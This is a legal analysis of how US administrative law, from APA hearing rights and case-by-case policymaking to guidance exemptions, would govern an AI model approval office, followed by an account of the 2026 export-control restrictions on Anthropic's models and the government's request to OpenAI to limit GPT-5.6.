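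When the Constitution requires a hearing, an informal one may be enough. To decide, courts weigh the private interest, the risk of error with and without extra procedures, and the cost to the government. In *Chemical Waste*, the D.C. Circuit doubted that formal procedures would make decisions much more accurate when the issues depended on technical data and policy judgments rather than a witness's truthfulness. The EPA also expected informal hearings to cost about half as much. But the court said that informality could be "troublesome" where an operator had a great deal of money at stake and a trial would greatly help resolve the issues. An AI developer might be in that position if it lost its main product because of one engineer's disputed account of a failed test.

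Courts rarely reach this weighing when a member of the public objects. West Chicago told the courts it had specific, documented concerns about the thorium site, including radioactive dust. The Seventh Circuit replied that "generalized health, safety and environmental concerns do not constitute liberty or property". Someone who fears that a stranger will use an AI model to make a weapon has a more diffuse interest than a city with the waste inside its borders.

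### Can outsiders insist on being heard?

An outsider's best hope in the APA itself is a sentence in section 555(b) that lets an "interested person" bring an issue or request in a proceeding to the agency or the officials handling the matter, provided this does not interfere with orderly public business. The sentence before it gives a "party" an unqualified right to appear, so Congress seems to have meant "interested person" to cover a wider group. Section 553 uses almost the same term, "interested persons", for the people who may comment on rules. An advocacy group with relevant evidence could reasonably argue that the office must at least accept its letter, unless doing so would disrupt the office's work.

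If that argument succeeds, the group gets a right to approach the office, which is less than a right to comment. Section 555(b) does not require the office to announce that a developer has applied, publish any of the safety case, wait for letters, or answer them. The lack of notice is probably the biggest problem. Even West Chicago, which had a statutory right to ask for a hearing, complained that nobody had told it about the company's request, and a judge had to order the NRC to notify the city. The qualification about orderly business would also make it easy for the office to justify turning away ten thousand emails, though it would be a weak reason to refuse a single careful memo.

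An outsider can get a little more by making a specific written request. Section 555(e) requires an agency to give prompt notice and a brief statement of the grounds when it denies a written "petition, or other request of an interested person" made in connection with an agency proceeding. If a group asked the office in writing to open a comment period and the office refused, the group could claim both. The office might write only a single sentence explaining that no law requires a comment period.

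Outsiders can also ask an agency to revoke a license, but they have no general right to a hearing on the request. *Illinois v. NRC* (1979), a case summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, describes a petition asking the NRC to revoke the license of a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant in Morris, Illinois. The NRC declined to revoke the license or open a proceeding. The Seventh Circuit found that neither the APA nor the Atomic Energy Act required a hearing on such a petition, and that the NRC's written response had been thorough enough.

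## Could an agency build its safety standard through one approval after another?

An agency can make a lot of general policy by deciding individual applications, usually without inviting public comment. If the AI office explains that it relied on a particular test in approving one model, later applicants will probably run the same test, even if no regulation requires it. Courts mostly let agencies make policy this way, but they object when an agency uses a case to announce a rule that wasn't needed to decide it.

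An AI office might well prefer to work this way because it would avoid the slow rulemaking that worries Mark and Scher, but fewer people would get a say. *Making Law Without Making Rules* (*Regulation*, 1981) points out that an agency can use a dispute with one company to settle what a whole industry must do, and the other companies have no right to be heard.

### What the Supreme Court allows

In the leading case, *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), a company that owned utilities needed the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve its reorganization. While its plans were pending, its managers bought preferred stock that would have become more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. They hid nothing, and no law or regulation prohibited the purchases. The Commission nevertheless required them to give up the stock at cost plus interest.

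The Court rejected this decision in 1943 because the Commission had relied on judicial precedents that didn't support it. The Commission then reached the same result based on its own experience with reorganizations, and the Court upheld it. The managers had argued that the Commission could only make a rule for future cases. The Court replied that agencies should make new policy through rules "as much as possible", but sometimes need to decide case by case. An agency may not have foreseen a problem, may not know enough to settle on a rule, or may face problems too varied for a rule to cover. The Court said the choice between the two methods lies "primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency".

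An office regulating frontier AI could plausibly give all three reasons. The Court also said that the lack of a rule on the subject would not justify the Commission in approving a plan that violated the statute's standards. By the same logic, the AI office would have to refuse a model that didn't meet the statutory safety standard, even if the office had published no criteria.

Justice Jackson dissented. He mocked the idea of deferring to the Commission's experience with a problem it had never faced, and objected that the managers had lost property under a law they could not have known about.

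The Commission issued its order in 1945, before the APA existed, and the Department of Justice's 1947 manual classified approvals of reorganizations as rule making. But the Court has since applied the same principle to agencies' choices under the APA.

The Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co* (1969) set a limit on this freedom. In 1966 the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections, heard complaints from unions that had lost votes at two companies that refused to give them employees' names and addresses. The Board invited selected employer groups and unions to give their views, then announced that employers would have to supply such lists. But it applied the requirement only to elections arranged more than 30 days later, so the two companies didn't have to comply.

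When another company, Wyman-Gordon, refused to supply a list, six of the nine justices thought the Board had made a rule without following the APA's procedure. Four of them still voted to enforce the Board's demand, because the Board had separately ordered Wyman-Gordon to hand over the list. Three other justices thought the Board had acted properly from the start, so the Board won seven to two.

The decision therefore forbids an agency from using a case to announce a rule that applies only to future cases. The AI office couldn't make such a rule valid by asking a few laboratories for their views, because consulting selected groups isn't enough. But the decision's effect was limited, since the Board could still impose the same requirement on each employer by a separate order. Justice Harlan complained in dissent that this let agencies evade the APA whenever they liked.

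The Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Company* (1974) confirmed that agencies still have considerable freedom to develop standards case by case. Bell's purchasing staff had voted for a union, and the company said they were managers, whom the labor law didn't protect. An appeals court held that the Board could depart from its earlier decisions on such staff only by making a rule. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that purchasing jobs varied so much between companies that a general standard might have little use, and that the Board could reasonably proceed one company at a time. The Court accepted that relying on individual cases might sometimes be an abuse of discretion, but found no abuse here.

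The Court was also satisfied that the people most immediately affected, the staff and the company, would get a full hearing. A full hearing is less reassuring for an AI approval, because the developer wants the office to accept its test and there may be nobody else in the proceeding to argue that the test is too easy.

### When courts have insisted on a rule

A minority of decisions go further and require rulemaking when a case would have broad effects. The best known is *Ford Motor Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1982), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An Oregon car dealer credited customers with only the wholesale value of their repossessed cars, resold the cars at retail prices and kept the surplus. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to stop. The court set the order aside because the practice was common across the industry and the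 FTC was changing the law in a way that other dealers would have to follow.

If courts took that reasoning literally, agencies could hardly set precedents, because any useful precedent affects people outside the case. Judge Reinhardt, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, thought the decision conflicted with *Chenery*, *Wyman-Gordon* and *Bell Aerospace*. He suggested that some of his colleagues might read it more narrowly. The narrower reading would depend on the fact that the FTC had already proposed a rule on similar credit practices and imposed its view on the dealer before finishing that rulemaking. In an earlier Ninth Circuit case, the immigration service had proposed a job-creation requirement for immigrant investors, left it out of the final regulation, and then added it through a decision in one case. On the narrower reading, the AI office would take a serious risk if it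 proposed a testing rule and then imposed the same test through an approval while public comments were still coming in.

*Brown-Forman Corp. v. NLRB* (2026) is a more recent and more serious challenge. It comes from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Before a union election at a bourbon distillery, Brown-Forman raised pay by $4 an hour and gave employees free bottles of bourbon. The union lost 45 to 14. The National Labor Relations Board found that the company had interfered with the election and ordered it to bargain with the union anyway.

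The Board relied on a standard it had announced in a 2023 case involving another company, Cemex. Under the old standard, the Board generally had to consider whether a fair new election was possible. In *Cemex*, it first used the old standard to order the company to bargain, then announced a new one that made such orders the default. It applied the new standard to Cemex too, which distinguishes the case from *Wyman-Gordon*. The Sixth Circuit still held, by two votes to one, that the new standard was invalid because the Board had not drawn it from the facts of *Cemex* or needed it to resolve the dispute. The Board had said the new standard was meant to deter other employers.

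The dissenting judge replied that *Bell Aerospace* had left this choice to the Board for over 50 years. DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that the ruling binds only within the Sixth Circuit but could guide challenges elsewhere. The ruling also depends partly on labor law, under which the Board decides cases to remedy violations. A licensing office decides what a company may do next, so a court should be less suspicious of the office for thinking about the future.

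### One test, three developers

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, apply to the AI office in turn. Alder's safety case relies on a test in which outside experts spend 200 hours trying to get past the model's safeguards. The office finds the test convincing and approves the model.

This approval doesn't require public comment, because the office decided a single application on the evidence in it. The office may explain its reasons even though other developers will read them. It would run a risk if it added that every future applicant must pass the same test. It needed to decide only that the test was good enough for Alder, so the extra sentence would look like the Board's announcement in *Cemex*. A court would probably treat that sentence as nonbinding and leave Alder's approval in place.

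Birch then submits a safety case based on close monitoring of users, without the 200-hour test. The office rejects it and cites its decision on Alder. The office still doesn't have to take public comment, because agencies may use their past decisions as precedents. But the Alder decision shows only that the test was enough for Alder, not that Birch's model is unsafe without it. In *Brown-Forman*, the Sixth Circuit criticized the Board for citing *Cemex* as precedent without explaining why the facts justified the new standard. If the office made the same mistake with Birch, a court would probably send the decision back for a better explanation, which would help Birch but wouldn't give the public a comment period.

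Finally, Cedar applies. It proposes a different test method and offers evidence that experts who continue past the current test's time limit often break the safeguards soon afterwards. The office refuses to consider the evidence because it has already decided the issue. Similarly, in *Wyman-Gordon*, a regional official refused to consider the company's objections to the voter list because the Board had rejected the same arguments in the earlier case.

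A claim that the office needed public comment would be strongest here, because the office would be treating the test as binding on everyone, although most of the people affected never had a chance to challenge it. Most courts still probably wouldn't require a comment period if the office had properly adopted the test while deciding the earlier applications. They would be more likely to tell the office to consider Cedar's evidence. The office could avoid most of the risk by considering that evidence from the start and explaining why it still preferred the test.

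An outsider who thinks the test is too lenient is worse off than Cedar. Each developer can at least argue about the test in its own application, but the outsider may have no chance to comment on any application and no right to join the proceeding.

### Notice, reliance and changes of course

The *Bell Aerospace* opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Due Process and Not*, gives some idea of when a new standard would be unfair to the company in the case. The Court noted that the Board was not imposing fines, damages or new liability for things people had done while relying in good faith on its earlier decisions. It also saw no proof that companies had relied on those decisions so heavily that the Board should be barred from reconsidering them.

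Refusing Birch's application would usually pass this legal test. Birch might lose months of work and a lot of money, but it could run the safety test and apply again. The Supreme Court accepted in *Chenery* that any decision on a new question has some retroactive effect, and told courts to weigh that effect against the harm of a result that goes against the statute. An office worried about mass-casualty attacks would have a strong argument that this harm outweighs the retroactive effect.

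If the office later decided that 200 hours was too short, fining Alder for having deployed its approved model would be much harder to defend. Alder would have relied on the office's permission and had no fair notice that it was doing anything wrong. The office could still require a longer test for Alder's next model.

The agency would still have to explain any change in its standard. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), it must show that it knows it is changing its policy and give good reasons. It needs a more detailed explanation if people have relied heavily on the old policy or if the new one rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings. These duties apply to orders as well as rules, and none requires the agency to seek public comment.

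### The FTC's data security cases

The FTC has spent more than two decades building a data security standard in roughly this way. Its statute prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices but doesn't specify how a company should protect customers' data. The agency has brought dozens of cases against companies with poor security, and most have settled. Lawyers study the complaints and settlements to work out what the agency regards as reasonable security.

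Critics say these settlements aren't really law. Companies often settle to avoid the cost of litigation, so no court tests the agency's theory, and other companies have to guess what "reasonable" means from cases they had no part in. Defenders reply that reasonable security depends on the business and the current threats, and that the complaints repeatedly describe the same basic failures. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog have compared the settlements to common law, which judges develop through their decisions.

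Courts have given each side some support. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), a hotel company that had been hacked three times argued that it had no fair notice of what the law required. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument and thought the FTC's earlier complaints could have helped the company see the risk. It found the FTC's settlements much less useful. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit refused to enforce an order that required a medical laboratory to overhaul its security without specifying how.

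The AI office would be in a stronger position because it would decide each application itself instead of negotiating settlements. But its decisions would guide other developers only if it published its reasons in some detail, which could be difficult when the evidence describes how to get past a model's safeguards.

### *Loper Bright* and major questions

*Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, mainly affects what an agency may decide. Suppose the AI statute banned models that pose an "unreasonable risk", and the office held in Alder's case that this covered only risks of mass death. A court would judge that reading for itself, whether it appeared in a rule or an order. If the statute instead told the office to choose suitable tests, the court would check that the office had stayed within that power and reasoned properly.

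The Sixth Circuit also relied on *Loper Bright*, reasoning that courts must determine the boundaries of an agency's authority and that some of those boundaries concern how the agency makes policy. That reasoning may appeal to other judges who are wary of agencies, but *Loper Bright* was not about the choice between rules and orders, and it did not overrule *Bell Aerospace*. The decision may also have made public comment slightly less attractive to agencies, because courts used to be more willing to defer to an interpretation that had gone through notice and comment, and agencies can no longer get that deference.

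The major questions doctrine also concerns the scope of an agency's powers. Courts expect Congress to have clearly authorized an agency before it claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. Mark and Scher conclude that approval regulation for AI would therefore need new legislation. In the running example, Congress has already passed that legislation, so the doctrine would matter only if the office stretched the law, for instance by refusing to approve safe models because they might put millions of people out of work. If Congress hadn't clearly given the office that power, holding a comment period wouldn't make up for the missing authorization.

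## Could an agency set its criteria in guidance without asking for comment?

An office could publish its criteria as guidance so that developers don't have to study past approvals to learn what evidence it expects. The APA lets it do this without public comment, as long as it remains willing to approve a safety case that departs from the guidance. If the guidance is binding in practice, a court can treat it as a rule and set it aside because the office skipped the comment period.

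### What the exemption covers

Section 553(b) (National Archives text) exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" from notice and comment, unless another statute requires notice or a hearing. In an interpretive rule, an agency explains what it thinks existing law means. For example, if the AI statute banned models that pose an "unreasonable risk", the office might announce that it reads that phrase to include the risk of the model's weights being stolen. In a policy statement, an agency explains how it plans to use its discretion, such as what kind of evidence it usually finds convincing.

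A rule with the force of law, often called a legislative rule, creates duties of its own. The office could refuse an application solely for breaking such a rule, without justifying the rule again. If the office used guidance instead, it would save time by skipping comment, but it would have to defend its criteria whenever an applicant challenged them. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Federal Power Commission* (1974), which concerned a policy on which customers should lose their gas first in a shortage, the D.C. Circuit said that an agency applying a policy statement must be ready to defend the policy as if it had never issued the statement.

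### How courts tell guidance from a rule

Courts give much more weight to what a document does than to what the agency calls it. They consider whether it binds the agency or the applicant, whether officials keep real discretion, and whether it creates a duty that is not already in the statute or regulations.

In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had bound itself through its "action levels" for contaminants. The level for aflatoxin, a cancer-causing poison that mould produces on corn, was 20 parts per billion, above which the FDA might take a producer to court. Consumer groups sued after the agency allowed 100 parts per billion in some corn from the 1980 harvest, for use as animal feed. The FDA said its action levels were only policy statements. The court disagreed because the agency had described them in mandatory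 terms and expected producers to get an exception before exceeding them, which would be unnecessary if the levels were only advice.

Judge Starr dissented on this point. The FDA would still have had to prove in court that a shipment was adulterated, so in his view the action level didn't have the force of law. The majority's approach is more useful to outsiders who think an agency is too lenient, as the consumer groups did here. If the AI office promised to accept any safety case with a certain test score, an advocacy group could make much the same argument.

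In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit set aside an entire EPA guidance document that had put pressure on permit applicants. A regulation required air pollution permits to include regular monitoring where the underlying standards had none. In the 1998 document, the EPA told state officials to add monitoring even where the standards already required some, if that monitoring wasn't good enough. Power companies and industry groups sued. The EPA pointed to the last paragraph, which described the document as guidance only, but the court dismissed that as boilerplate. The rest read like commands, and EPA staff were insisting on them when they reviewed permits.

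In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), however, the same court dismissed the industry's challenge to water quality conditions that the EPA had recommended for coal mining permits in Appalachia. The industry said that states had little choice about adopting the conditions, but the court reasoned that states and applicants were legally free to ignore them. A company that was denied a permit could sue at that point. After this decision, a developer that only feels pressure from guidance will probably have to wait until it is refused approval before it can sue.

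In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that the department needed notice and comment to require eight-foot fences, because the requirement went beyond interpreting its regulation. The regulation required animal enclosures to be strong enough to contain the animals. In an internal memo, the department told its inspectors that dangerous animals needed a perimeter fence at least eight feet high, and it penalised an Indiana dealer in big cats whose fence was six feet. The eight-foot minimum couldn't be derived from the words "strong enough", because seven and a half feet or nine would fit them just as well. Safety case criteria are likely to include many numerical requirements like this.

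If a document really is interpretive, the agency can also change it without comment. The Labor Department said in 2006 that mortgage loan officers generally weren't entitled to overtime pay, and in 2010 it said that they were. A trade association sued, relying on a D.C. Circuit doctrine that an agency needed notice and comment to significantly change a settled interpretation of its own regulation. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the doctrine because the APA doesn't require comment to issue an interpretive rule, and so doesn't require it to amend one.

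The AI office could therefore reverse its published reading of "unreasonable risk" without advance notice, though it would have to give reasons. But *Perez* doesn't help an agency that has mislabelled a binding rule as interpretive. The parties had argued the case on the assumption that the 2010 document was interpretive, so the Court didn't decide how to distinguish the two kinds of rule.

### One document, two wordings

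Suppose the office writes a short document on safety cases that rely on safeguards. In one version, the office "will generally look for" evidence that outside experts spent at least 200 hours trying to get past the safeguards. In the other, applications without this evidence "will be refused".

The second version is almost certainly a rule, even with a disclaimer on the last page. It decides the outcome for every applicant, and the 200-hour figure, like the eight-foot fence, can't be derived from the statute, which only mentions unreasonable risk. If the office refused Birch, the developer that relied on close monitoring of its users, only because it hadn't run the test, a court would probably also set aside the refusal.

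The first version is probably a policy statement, so the office can publish it immediately, without responding to anyone who thinks 200 hours is too few. But staff then have to consider Birch's monitoring evidence on its merits.

Now suppose that staff treat the first version as compulsory. Over a year they receive nine applications without the test and return all nine with the same paragraph, without assessing the other evidence. A court could find that "generally" has little effect in practice and that the office should have asked for public comment. The nine refusals alone wouldn't prove that staff treated the test as compulsory, since all nine safety cases might have been weak. Better evidence would be an internal checklist on which a missing test means automatic rejection, or an email telling a developer not to bother applying without one.

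Like Cedar, a refused developer could instead argue that the office never considered its evidence, which is easier to prove than a general practice. Outsiders, by contrast, would worry that staff were checking each application for the test, reading little else, and approving every one that included it.

Most developers would probably run the test anyway. *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* (2024), published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, argues that many guidance documents bind companies in practice. That seems especially likely in licensing, where the company needs the agency's permission and 200 hours of testing costs far less than a delayed launch. But under *National Mining*, this kind of pressure isn't enough to require public comment.

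Congress can also use the word "guidance" for binding requirements. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that lapsed without passing, would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. One provision listed issuing "guidance" among the office's functions, but it referred to another provision that called for "required standards" on adversarial testing. Because developers would have had to implement those standards or face fines of up to $1 million a day, the standards would have been rules whatever the bill called them. The office would also have had to use "standardized rubrics" to judge whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. A rubric with a fixed pass mark would probably have needed public comment too, while one that listed topics for reviewers to consider might not have.

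### The FDA's good guidance practices

Congress can require comment on guidance even though the APA doesn't, and in 1997 it did so for the FDA, which approves drugs and medical devices. The agency must develop guidance with public participation. It must involve the public before using any guidance that contains a first interpretation of a law, a more than minor change of policy, or a complex or highly controversial scientific issue, unless doing so isn't feasible or appropriate. For minor changes and existing practices, it can invite comments when it issues the document.

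The FDA's regulations call its more important guidance documents Level 1 guidance. The agency announces a draft in the Federal Register, takes comments, and then prepares a final version with any changes it considers appropriate. It doesn't have to publish an answer to each significant comment, as it would under section 553.

The guidance still isn't binding, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the law, but FDA staff may depart from guidance only with an appropriate justification and a supervisor's agreement. Under a similar system at the AI office, a reviewer persuaded by Birch's monitoring evidence would need a supervisor to agree to depart from the guidance. That would make decisions more consistent but also give a busy reviewer a reason to insist on the 200-hour test. If Congress copied the FDA's system, the public could comment on the office's general criteria but would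 gain no right to comment on a particular safety case.

### Federal policy on guidance in late 2026

No executive order now clearly requires agencies across the government to take comment on guidance. President Trump's Executive Order 13891 (2019) required them to allow at least 30 days for comment on significant guidance, but President Biden revoked it in 2021. Most of the 32 departments and agencies that had adopted procedures under the order then dropped them, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026).

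The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Trump Regulatory Policy* (2025) records that Trump revoked Biden's revocation of the 2019 order in January 2025, but this doesn't seem to have revived the order. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) borrows a definition from the order "when that order was in effect". Pacific Legal Foundation staff were still calling for new limits in May 2026, in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Backdoor rulemaking* (2026).

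The Office of Management and Budget's *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices* (2007) requires an agency preparing economically significant guidance to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them, unless an exemption applies, as Crowell & Moring's *Good Guidance Practices and Other Regulatory Management Reforms* explains. Guidance usually qualifies if it affects the economy by at least $100 million a year, which criteria for releasing frontier models could easily do. If the AI office were part of an executive department such as Commerce, it should therefore expect to take comment on its criteria. But the bulletin is a tool of internal management, and an advocacy group couldn't sue to enforce it.

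Some departments have gone further. The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), in force since May 27, 2026, requires at least 30 days of comment on significant guidance and a public response to major concerns. Guidance that raises "novel legal or policy issues" counts as significant, whatever it costs. Staff must avoid words like "must" except when describing an existing legal requirement or instructing colleagues, and each document must state that there is more than one way to comply. The "will be refused" version would fail this review. The department can skip comment for good cause, and the procedures don't cover guidance on military or foreign affairs functions.

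The Department of Justice's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025), a memo from the Attorney General to the department's own staff, condemns guidance that substitutes for rulemaking. Neither department's policy would bind a new AI office elsewhere in the government. The U.S. Senate's *Guidance Clarity Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that a Senate committee approved that year, would require a clarity statement on certain guidance, a much smaller change than requiring a comment period.

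### Other ways to avoid comment

Even if its criteria were binding, the office might be able to avoid comment under another exemption in Section 553(b), which covers rules of "agency organization, procedure, or practice". In *JEM Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1994), the Federal Communications Commission had adopted a rule without comment that let it dismiss flawed applications for radio licenses without letting applicants correct them. The D.C. Circuit held that the rule was procedural, even though it had made an applicant lose its chance at a license. The AI office could probably set deadlines, require a standard format and reject incomplete safety cases in the same way. It couldn't make the 200-hour test procedural by adding a box for it to the application form, because the office would still be deciding how much evidence of safety is enough.

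A procedural rule can also affect the public too much to be exempt from comment. The Transportation Security Administration started using body scanners at airports without taking comment, and the D.C. Circuit held in 2011 that it should have. But the court let the agency keep using the scanners while it corrected the mistake, according to the legal overview *Rulemaking*. Someone who wins such a case may therefore get a comment period while the policy stays in effect.

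An agency that skips comment for good cause has to explain in the rule itself why comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest, and courts read this exception narrowly. In *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. EPA* (2012), one manufacturer was about to run out of the credits that let it sell engines that didn't meet a pollution standard. The EPA issued a rule without comment that let the company pay penalties and keep selling. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down because the emergency was the company's own problem. An AI office that rushed out new criteria to suit one developer's launch date would probably lose for the same reason. The office would have a much better case if it had just learned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in a common safeguard. The general speed of AI development would be a weak reason, since it would always excuse the office from taking comment.

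The Trump administration has encouraged agencies to use the good cause exception more often, but mainly to repeal rules. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*, the White House told agencies in an October 2025 memo to rely on good cause when they withdraw regulations that are "facially unlawful". An office could try to use that policy to scrap its safety criteria without public comment, but using it to adopt them would be harder. The memo doesn't change what courts accept as good cause.

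Section 553(a) exempts some subjects, including government contracts, from the whole section, according to the U.S. Code (2011). The government could therefore put safety criteria in its contracts to buy AI models without using the APA's comment procedure, though procurement law has its own publication requirements. Those criteria would bind only companies that wanted to sell to the government.

The exemption for military and foreign affairs functions is potentially the broadest. It applies only "to the extent" that a rule involves such a function, so the office couldn't rely on it just because a model might help someone build a weapon. Several courts have required agencies claiming the foreign affairs exemption to show that public comment would have clearly undesirable international consequences. A rule on sharing model weights with allied armies would probably qualify, but criteria for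 selling a chatbot to the American public probably wouldn't. In March 2025, however, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of technology and data across US borders are a foreign affairs function. Since nearly every frontier model has users abroad, the office could cite that declaration for almost any release, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give it.

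## What procedure did the US government follow when it restricted and cleared models in 2026?

The government restricted and cleared models through private letters, requests and meetings, and the public had no chance to comment at any stage. It didn't have to rely on the exceptions in section 553 of the APA. For Anthropic's models, it used export control law, which Congress has exempted from most of the APA. It seems to have issued no binding order for OpenAI's model.

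### The June 2 executive order

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on May 21 but postponed the signing, saying the order might get in the way of the US lead over China. The administration had reportedly considered requiring reviews of new models but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order the president signed on June 2, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models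 were covered.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme, but the clause doesn't ban licensing altogether, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department kept its export control powers and used them ten days later.

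### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of their report.

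A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required Anthropic to get "an individually-validated license" before exporting either model anywhere or making it available to any "foreign person", and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

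Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter didn't give the facts behind that concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, meaning a way to bypass a model's safeguards.

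The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts the government's case as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that several less capable models could also find them, and that every model it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack.

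On June 26, a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique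 more than 99 per cent of the time. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, tested the new safeguards.

The imaginary AI office might well attach similar conditions when it approves a safety case. But it would have a statutory safety standard to apply, whereas Commerce had published no standard for deciding when a model's safeguards were good enough.

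### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. On June 26, OpenAI began a limited preview, which it said was at the government's request.

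CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the company released the model two days later. A White House official disputed this account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted". But OpenAI said it had received a green light, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (2026). Altman did not say what the "many changes" were.

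The White House official was probably right about the law. No known statute or order prohibited OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6, so there was no ban for an approval to lift. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order (S&P Global, 2026).

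### The unpublished framework

In early August, the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The final version reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, according to Axios' August 4 report, *Scoop* (2026).

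In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials showed the text to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies were essentially working from memory. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry still didn't know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

Asking three companies for their views isn't notice and comment, as most of the justices made clear in *Wyman-Gordon*. But a truly voluntary framework doesn't need notice and comment, because it binds nobody. If officials treated it as compulsory, a developer could argue that it was really a rule, as the power companies did in *Appalachian Power*. That argument would be hard to make without a copy of the framework.

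*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. On October 30, the government replied that all 30 records it had found were exempt, including a seven-page framework dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One of the exemptions it claimed for the framework protects classified information, although The Next Web had reported that the tests and threshold were classified but the framework itself was not.

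### How export control law avoids the APA

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control items with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Many of these controls work through a public list that exporters check to see whether they need a license.

BIS can require a license without adding anything to the list by sending an is-informed letter, which privately notifies one company that a particular export now needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publicly announcing broader restrictions. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth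 of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. The other is section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

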